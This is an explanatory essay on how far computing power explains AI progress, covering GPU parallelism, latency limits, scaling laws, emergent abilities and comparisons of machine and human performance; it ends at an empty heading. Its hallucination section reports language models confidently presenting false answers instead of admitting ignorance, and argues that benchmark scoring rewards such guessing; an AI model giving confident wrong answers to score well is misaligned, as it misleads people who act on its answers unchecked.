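Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by placing their experts on different GPUs. Each expert is a sub-network, and a layer contains many alternative ones, from which a small router selects which will process each token. The token's data then has to cross the network to its expert, and the result has to come back. *X-MoE* (2025) measured the delay for this exchange on Frontier, an American supercomputer. The delay stayed fairly steady from 32 to 256 GPUs and rose sharply beyond that, probably because a rack holds 256 GPUs and larger groups have to share the network between racks.

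| What developers split | What crosses the links | When | Amount in the eight-GPU example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients for the whole model | Once per update | 256 MB |
| Layers | Results going forward, gradients coming back | Once in each direction for each part of the batch | 50 MB each way |
| Matrices | Partial results | Four times per layer | 50 MB every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds |
| Experts | Token data going out, results coming back | In every layer that has experts | Varies with the router's choices |

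How often GPUs exchange data matters as much as how much they exchange. To combine 50 megabytes in a ring of eight, each GPU must send 88 megabytes. Splitting matrices requires this every 1.5 milliseconds, which takes almost 59 gigabytes per second, while a fast network link of 400 gigabits per second carries only 50 gigabytes per second. Splitting the data needs less than 1 gigabyte per second in the same example, because the GPUs work for about 0.6 seconds between exchanges. Developers therefore usually split matrices only among GPUs inside one machine, where the links are much faster, and use the other splits between machines.

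Large training runs split the work in several ways at once, and multiplying the splits together gives the number of GPUs. Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, was trained on 4,096 GPUs, with the data split 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways. The last stage of training for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 GPUs, according to *RAPID-LLM* (2025). It split the matrices 8 ways, the layers 16 ways, the data 8 ways and each long text 16 ways.

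### The work that extra chips cannot speed up

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the benefit of adding processors when some of the work has to happen in order. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of processors, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose 95% of a job can run in parallel. Twenty chips make it about 10 times faster, 100 chips make it 17 times faster and 1,000 chips make it 19.6 times faster. Adding chips shrinks the time spent on the parallel part towards zero, but the other 5% of the job takes as long as before, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times.

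At the scale of modern training, 16,384 chips can achieve half of their ideal speed-up only if no more than about 0.006% of the work is serial. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Amdahl's law assumes identical processors and a fixed division between serial and parallel work. Training does not quite fit the second assumption, because developers can use larger batches on larger clusters, which increases the parallel part.

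Some steps are hard to run in parallel. Granger explains in *The encroachment of artificial intelligence* that steps can run in parallel only if none of them depends on another's result, and that there is no general method for making dependent steps independent. A search engine can search millions of pages in parallel, but it then has to combine and rank the results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) emphasize in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that, during training, each layer depends on the output of the layer before it, and each batch depends on the parameters as updated by the previous batch.

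### Limits from memory and links

A chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. If it can fetch and calculate at the same time, a task takes as long as the slower of the two, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026). Suppose a chip does 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its memory delivers 8 terabytes per second. A model with 50 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes, so reading it takes 12.5 milliseconds. Producing one token takes about two FLOPs per parameter, or 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic. A chip serving one user would therefore spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory. Serving 250 users together would make the two times equal, because the chip could use each parameter for all of them before fetching the next.

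The same limit affects training when developers split the work into pieces that are too small. Multiplying two square tables with d rows and columns takes about 2d³ FLOPs but moves only about 3d² numbers to and from memory. With d = 3,000, the chip does 2,000 FLOPs for every number it moves, but with d = 300 it does only 200. Spreading a model over more chips gives each chip smaller tables, until moving the numbers takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

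Links between machines cause larger losses. In *TRANSIT* (2026), slowing one machine's link from 400 to 100 gigabits per second halved the speed of a job on 16 machines, because the other 15 had to wait for that machine. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) found that exchanges within a group of GPUs must exceed about 256 megabytes to use the full capacity of the links, so splitting data into many small exchanges wastes much of it.

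Engineers can recover some of this loss. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a "communication wall" in training the Apertus models. The team reached about 80% of the ideal speed-up on 4,096 GPUs after combining many small exchanges into fewer large ones and making other changes. Si and colleagues shortened each training step for Meta's Llama 4 by up to 12% with better communication software.

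Epoch AI estimated that a training run that had to finish in three months would start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, because moving data would begin to take longer than the arithmetic. That was about 400 times the largest known run in 2024, and developers would reach it in about three years at the growth rate of the time.

Training also faces a harder limit, which Epoch calls the latency wall. A model with 120 layers performs two multiplications per layer in both the forward and the backward pass, with a wait of 9 microseconds after each, so the waits add up to about 4.3 milliseconds per update. Three months allows about 1.8 billion such updates, or 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 4 million tokens per update. Under the common rule of training on 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs to train. Adding chips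 cannot raise this limit, because the waits happen one after another. Faster links could raise it, but latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017.

Changing the training method might help more. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but with diminishing returns past a certain size. A 2024 study found that the useful batch size grows faster than Epoch had assumed, which would move the point where efficiency starts to fall to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. Models could also have fewer but wider layers, like the brain, which can recognize things quickly in a hundred steps or fewer.

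*Agora* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of slow links. It reports training an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet and calculates that such training gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data sent to the next layer, so the chips have more work to do while they wait for data. The calculation still needs to be tested on larger models. It is compatible with Epoch's analysis, which assumes that every copy of the model stops to synchronize and that the run ends on schedule, whereas *Agora* lets the copies exchange updates in the background.

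### Connections inside the model

The links between chips are separate from the connections inside a model, which stay the same whether the model runs on one chip or a thousand. The largest language models have around a trillion parameters, and the cortex has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. If each parameter counts as a connection, the cortex has roughly 150 times as many. The comparison is loose, because a chip can use the same parameter for thousands of tokens per second, while a synapse carries about one spike per second.

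Language models also have a more flexible kind of connection, called attention, which links the tokens in a text. For each token, the model computes one list of numbers describing what information would be useful there, a second describing the information the token can supply, and a third holding that information. It compares the first list with the second list of every other token, turns the results into weights, and adds up the third lists in proportion to those weights. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" can draw heavily on "trophy". In most chatbots, a token can only draw on earlier ones. The links depend on the text, so they change from one sentence to another while the model's parameters stay the same.

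The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 131,000 tokens has about 17 billion. For short texts, the rest of the model takes much more arithmetic than these comparisons. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat attention as a small part of the computation for most of training, when texts are usually much shorter than the layers are wide. With longer texts it becomes a large part, and chips that divide the text among them must exchange data for attention too.

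The brain could not wire its neurons together this way. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, calculated that if every neuron in the human cortex could connect with every other, the extra wiring would push the neurons so far apart that signals would take seconds to arrive. With dense local wiring and only sparse long-distance connections, the delay is about 20 milliseconds. They estimated that a network in which every neuron can reach every other can have at most about 10,000 neurons if signals have to arrive within a millisecond. Feldman and colleagues noted a similar limit for vision. The retina sends its signals through more than a million cells, which form around 10¹² pairs, so the brain cannot have a separate neuron for each possible line between two points. Attention avoids such limits by calculating links as they are needed, without a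 separate wire for each one.

### Brain-like wiring, ambiguity and novelty

Feldman and colleagues thought that parallel networks were a natural way to resolve ambiguity. Their example network for the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways, had 26 units and 138 links. Units that fit the same view strengthened each other and units for rival views suppressed each other, until the network settled on one consistent view. A similar network, from work by Gary Cottrell, handled the sentence "Bob threw a ball". It first settled on an object flying through the air, but when the words "for charity" followed, the units for a dance and for hosting it became stronger, and this reading replaced the first.

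The Rochester group simulated these networks in software that handled each unit and link with a separate function call, so the networks did not need parallel hardware. A parallel machine using the same rules for updating the units would have reached the same reading sooner. The networks also are not evidence that more connections produce better judgment, because the researchers chose the units and links for each problem themselves.

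Neuromorphic chips copy the brain more closely. They keep memory next to simple artificial neurons that communicate in spikes, which avoids much of the waiting for memory. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Such hardware is attractive mainly because it can save time and energy. A trained network gives the same answers on a different chip, apart from small rounding differences, so brain-like hardware could improve the handling of ambiguity or novelty only indirectly, by making it practical to train a larger network or one that runs badly on GPUs. Granger argues that adding more features of real brains might greatly improve neural networks, but that nobody yet knows which features produce which abilities.

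There is better evidence about connections within a model. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared models that use attention with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. With the same number of parameters, both predicted tokens near the start of a passage about equally well, but the LSTMs did worse on later tokens. Direct connections to earlier text therefore helped even without extra parameters. Earlier text often settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, so these connections probably help with ambiguity, but the comparison did not measure that separately or test unfamiliar tasks.

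Attention, the design with more connections, also makes better use of parallel hardware. During training, an LSTM has to process a 1,000-token passage in 1,000 consecutive steps, because each summary depends on the one before. An attention layer can process all 1,000 tokens at once, since the whole passage is already available. GPUs became much more useful for language once there was a method that could use their parallel capacity.

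## Where machines are already faster and more accurate than people

A machine can beat a person on speed, volume or accuracy, and a lead in one does not guarantee a lead in the others. Suppose an office has a thousand letters to translate. A program that works more slowly than a person can still translate more letters in an hour if the office runs a hundred copies of it. A program that writes each word faster than a person can take longer to finish a letter if it writes ten drafts first. If a program gets one letter in five wrong, running it faster does not lower that error rate.

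### The speed of human thought

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people think and act at an overall rate of about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 20 bits can pick out one item from about a million (2²⁰). In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an item within a few seconds, and a good guesser often identifies it from 20 answers, so the first player is choosing at 10 bits per second or less.

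The method is to count how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter to the task. A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, compared with 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists seem to rely on this predictability, because they slow down sharply when copying random characters.

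Slow fingers are not the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or 65 bits, and a recent record holder spent 5.5 seconds looking, which is 11.8 bits per second with no solving moves to make. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* notes that Zheng and Meister ran no experiments for their estimate and took their figures from earlier studies and world records. Some of them are well above 10:

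| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits (record) | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft (professional) | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards (record) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, questioned in The New York Times (2024) whether the estimate of 10 bits per second captures the full flow of information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. The brain has to control both, so the estimate understates how much the brain controls. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also calls the figure contested, but accepts that the step-by-step part of human thinking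 runs at tens of bits per second.

Even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister calculate that the six million color-sensing cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is their estimate for the output of a whole person. They regard this gap as unexplained. It is hard to square with the idea that the human lead comes from parallelism, because the brain's enormous parallel capacity does not let people do several demanding things at once. It doesn't refute that idea, because the brain may do a great deal of parallel work to make each small choice a good one.

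### How fast models write, and how long they take

Language models write much faster than people can read. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* that Anthropic's strongest public model writes 103 tokens per second at its highest effort setting. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so this is about 77 words per second, or almost 390 bits per second at the 5 bits per word that Zheng and Meister use for typing. That is nearly 40 times the typist's rate and 9 to 14 times people's reading rate. Artificial Analysis measures OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens per second, or about 200 bits per second. Fable 5.2 also has a fast mode that costs twice as much and is up to 2.5 times faster, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

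At the same setting, however, Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes to produce the first word of its answer, because it first writes out its reasoning. At 103 tokens per second, that is long enough for about 24,000 tokens. It averages 44 minutes per task on the firm's Intelligence Index, a set of nine tests that includes coding, science and office work, and 71 of the 73 models in the ranking are quicker. For a simple question, such as the capital of Peru, a person who knows the answer or a model on a lower setting would be faster. GPT-6 Astra at low effort starts its answer in about two and a half seconds.

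The lead in volume is bigger and easier to extend. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens, or about 206 million words, to complete the Intelligence Index. Writing that much without a break would take one copy a month and a typist at 120 words a minute more than three years. A thousand copies, each with its own chips and tasks, write a thousand times as much. People then become the bottleneck, because a reader checking every word would fall behind even a single copy within seconds. The value of the output therefore depends heavily on how often it is right.

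### Games and contests

In chess, faster search made programs more accurate. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second. Go has far too many possible moves for fast search alone to work. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, combined search with neural networks that judged positions and suggested moves. The networks were trained on human games and on games AlphaGo played against itself.

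A machine that beats champions can still have serious blind spots. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human professional. He slowly encircled a group of stones in a way that good human players would notice and stop. Researchers had found this strategy by training another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. KataGo's superhuman average accuracy reflected the kinds of positions it normally encountered.

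Programming contests allow a clear comparison between people and more general systems. At the 2025 ICPC, the top university programming contest, teams had five hours to write programs for 12 problems. The organizers ran each program on hidden test cases and told the team whether it had passed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. By OpenAI's account, its system solved 11 on the first submission but needed nine submissions for the hardest, so it relied on the contest's checking to reach a perfect score.

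At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students write proofs, which graders mark line by line. AFP reported in July that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100% on the 2026 problems. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores. The systems outscored the other contestants, about 99% of an already select group. They tied with the top seven, and because no one can score above 100%, the results don't show whether the systems are better than those seven.

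### Breast cancer screening

Doctors work on problems that are not fully specified. Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results *The Lancet* published in 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast X-rays read in one of two ways. For half of them, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard in much of Europe. For the other half, an AI system first scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then usually read it, or two if the risk was high.

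Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Another 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other were found before the next round of screening. The AI-supported method therefore caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the other group. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings.

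This is better evidence than most tests of medical AI provide, because the assignment was random and the researchers followed the women afterwards. But it does not show whether a machine is better than a radiologist, since radiologists made the decisions in both groups. The difference between 82 and 93 missed cancers could also easily be due to chance, and some of the extra cancers that screening found may have been too slow-growing to ever cause harm.

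### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Accuracy also depends on what a system does when it lacks the answer. Language models often hallucinate, meaning they present something false as fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics from law to software. The models have no search engine or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

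The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were false. On the other half of those questions, it gave a partial answer or responded that it did not know.

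In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The model was second in the firm's overall ranking, and only Fable 5.2 answered more of the factual questions correctly. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

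The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The numbers for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are partly inferred from their net scores. The figures for Fable 5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
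| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers and has the highest net score, but about one in eight of its definite answers is wrong. Argon's rate is about one in 24, though it gives no full answer to half the questions. Someone who can check the answers may well prefer Fable 5.2, while someone who will act on them unchecked may prefer Argon. The error rates are not perfectly comparable, because when a model gets more questions right, the ones left for it to guess on are harder.

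Scale cannot fully explain these differences. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, but its name indicates only 1.7 billion parameters, perhaps a thousandth as many as the largest models have. It presumably knows far less than they do, but it guesses less often. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's overall intelligence score did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively.

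Changes between versions also point to training. OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. It then crept up again: on the current questions, GPT-6 Astra is at 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. (The question set changed in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) took out questions that had become too easy or were already public, and revised ambiguous ones. Argon's rate on the old set was 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so its 4% on the new one is no sign of improvement.)

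More run-time compute does not necessarily help either. The same trained model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Longer reasoning may lead a model to answer questions it would otherwise have left blank, getting some right and making confident mistakes on others.

The way developers score models is one likely cause of the spread. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2025 argument that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while an honest "I don't know" is worth nothing. Training a model to do well on such tests teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, as in the net score, the same guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.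 Changing the penalty takes no extra hardware. But the companies do not publish how much computing went into each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the spread is due to scoring rules and how much to size or data.

None of this shows that people are better, since the firm reports no human results on these questions and people also bluff. A fair comparison would give lawyers the law questions with the same instructions and count how often they made up an answer.

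### Clear goals, complete information and checkable answers

In chess, Go and the two contests, the goal is clear, competitors get all the relevant information at the start, and somebody can tell afterwards who won or whether an answer was right. Research mathematics, where machines have now settled some famous open problems, also has answers that experts or software can check.

Complete information was the first of these conditions that machines stopped needing. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat leading professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em without seeing their cards. Breast screening also involves much uncertainty, but both tasks still have a clear measure of success. A poker player's winnings add up over thousands of hands, and later tests and follow-up eventually show which women had cancer. Such a measure seems to matter more than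 complete information, because developers can train on the results and outsiders can confirm that a machine outperformed people.

Programming tasks vary in how clearly success is measured. A contest program only has to pass the tests. FrontierCode, a benchmark of work on real open-source software, counts a change as successful only if the project's maintainer would accept it, which depends partly on whether other programmers can follow the code. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score Artificial Analysis reported on version 1.1, at 56%. The drop from a perfect contest score is consistent with machines doing worse when success is less clearly measured, although FrontierCode tasks also involve much larger programs, which may explain part of the drop.

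The best evidence against the pattern comes from office work. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or preparing a spreadsheet, and most of them have no single right answer. Artificial Analysis has judges compare pairs of results without knowing who produced them, then converts their preferences into Elo ratings, as in chess. Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 in its June version, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818. Under the Elo formula, an 818-point lead means judges should prefer the model's work about 99% of the time.

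That would be an overwhelming win on open-ended work, but the judges were AI models, which may favor how models write or miss a mistake that a client would notice at once. The result would be much stronger if experienced people in each occupation preferred the model's work by a similar margin without knowing who had produced it.

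## What more training compute buys

In 2020, Jared Kaplan's group at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that their error fell along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grew. A formula that describes such a curve is called a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to estimate how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. Anthropic has a team for this called Science of Scaling. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, described the job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models."

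### The scaling law and a worked example

The error in these formulas is called the loss. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

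The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the error from the model being too small, and the third is the error from training on too little text. Both terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow, while E stays the same, so those two terms are the reducible error.

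Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs). For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a sum, which takes two FLOPs per parameter. Calculating how to change the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs, but they got the constants wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the colors of the dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded one exponent too much. The corrected version is

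L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a reducible error of 0.157. The table shows what more compute would do.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
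| 10 times, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 10 times, all on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.112 | 1.929 |
| 1,000 times, split evenly | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |
| 1,000 times, all on size | 70 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 1.900 |

Splitting a tenfold increase in compute evenly between model size and data means multiplying each by √10, or about 3.2, which removes about a third of the reducible error. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and reduces the error by less. Halving Chinchilla's reducible error would take about 50 times the compute.

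The bottom row of the table matters for the claim that machines mainly lack computing power. With 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, no model can get its reducible error below 0.075, however big it is, so beyond a certain point more compute helps only if there is also more text.

An even split works well because the two exponents are almost equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then stays nearly constant as compute grows. For Chinchilla's data the ratio is about 20. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's group recommended larger models trained on less text because it had relied on the early part of training runs. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were therefore trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Because Chinchilla divided its compute better, it scored more than seven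 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with about the same training compute and a quarter of the parameters.

These constants are now mostly of historical interest, because they describe one design trained on one mixture of text. The formula also becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found this by fitting it to small runs and testing it on runs that used up to 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that cuts the error by about two thirds when predicting larger models in one set of runs, though it is hardly any better for the most distant predictions in that set.

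### The error that no scaling removes

Suppose a letter begins, "My sister's favorite color is". A reader who has never met the sister can rule out "Tuesday" but can't know whether the next word is "green" or "blue". Even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over several colors, so it would still have some loss. E is an estimate of this remaining loss, averaged over all the text.

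Raising e to the power of a model's loss gives the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among at each point. For Chinchilla, that number is 7.2. Ten times the compute would lower it to 6.8, and unlimited compute and data would lower it only to 6.2. So most of what makes text hard to predict is ambiguity that scaling can't remove. The best a model can do is learn which continuations are reasonable and how likely each one is.

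E depends on the type of text, how it is cut into tokens and what information the predictor has, so it is not a limit on intelligence in general. Somebody who knows the sister, for example, can predict the letter better. E is also an extrapolation, since nobody can train an infinitely large model. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's entire reducible error. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on a different collection of web text. Its exponents were both 0.35, which again means that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible error, and its value for E works out at 1.87.

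### Why lower error is not the same as more ability

Language models passed people at predicting text years ago, but this did not make them more intelligent than people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) had people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants did worse than even the smaller versions of GPT-3, which could do hardly anything else as well as a person.

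One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and only a few tokens in a text depend on any particular ability. Suppose a 1,000-token passage contains a sum whose answer is a single token. Learning to do the sum might raise the probability a model gives the right answer from 1% to 90%. That lowers the loss on this token by ln 90, or about 4.5, but lowers the average for the passage by only 0.0045. Ten times the compute lowered the average by 0.053 in the example above, so learning arithmetic would account for less than a tenth of that, and the rest could come from learning unrelated facts, such as the names of minor footballers.

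Still, loss and performance are closely related when the training text stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on exams and math problems, whether they reached it by being larger or by training for longer. This does not hold across different training texts, since a model trained on a lot of code will program better than one with the same loss trained mostly on novels.

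### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If this is right, we can infer little from scores on a test of novelty that stay flat as models grow, because the ability might appear at the next size up.

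Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The score therefore stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model's accuracy per token improves steadily.

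Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, most of the sudden jump turned into a steady improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, occurred under two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

This explains many of the jumps but doesn't make them unimportant. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account, so an all-or-nothing score is the right one for the person making it. Du and colleagues also found that some abilities stay at chance level until the loss falls below a threshold, even with scores that give partial credit. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that, over a short period of training, small models develop a mechanism for continuing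 patterns that appeared earlier in the text, and their loss drops visibly as this happens. So at least some sudden changes are real, though scoring probably contributed a lot to most of the ones that made the idea famous.

If a test gives no partial credit, a score of zero at three model sizes is weak evidence that scaling won't help, but it isn't evidence that scaling will help. Researchers can often tell which is true by measuring how close the wrong answers are to the correct ones.

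### Growth in the supply of computing

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. If training runs grew only that fast, the reducible error would fall by a third every two and a half years under the old formula.

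The leading companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they can't increase their share forever. Once they use most of the supply, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production much further would change the whole economy.

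Money may run short as well. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest companies plan projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits, but concludes from Anthropic's deals that financing probably won't stop growth soon. Rising revenue helps fund this spending. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, calculated that sustaining the growth in compute until 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of power. Delays in the links between chips also limit a single training run, however much money and power are available.

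### Dividing progress between compute and methods

A better method can substitute for more compute, so a design that reaches a given loss with a tenth of the operations is equivalent to ten times as many chips. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months across models released between 2012 and 2023. But they attributed between 60% and 95% of the total improvement to growth in compute, which was even faster.

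The earlier work implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient over those eleven years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. When they removed the important ones from small models one at a time, the combined gain came to less than tenfold. Other inventions from the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten. Most of the missing gain came from switching from LSTMs to transformers, the design built around attention. This switch makes little difference at small scale, but its advantage grows with compute.

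Suppose, for illustration, that an old method's reducible error falls in proportion to C^−0.10, where C is compute, and a new method's falls in proportion to C^−0.15. Both start out equal. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the old method would need about 32 times as much compute as the new one to match it. After a millionfold increase, it would need 1,000 times as much. The new method's efficiency advantage grows only because more compute is used, not because the method has improved.

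There is no single correct way to divide the credit between the transformer and the extra chips, because the chips would have achieved far less without the transformer, which would itself have been a minor improvement without them. This fits Sutton's pattern, in which the methods that matter are the ones that can use more computation. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing the statistical assumptions can change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold, and much of what researchers have called better algorithms may be better training data.

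### What the falling price of a test score means

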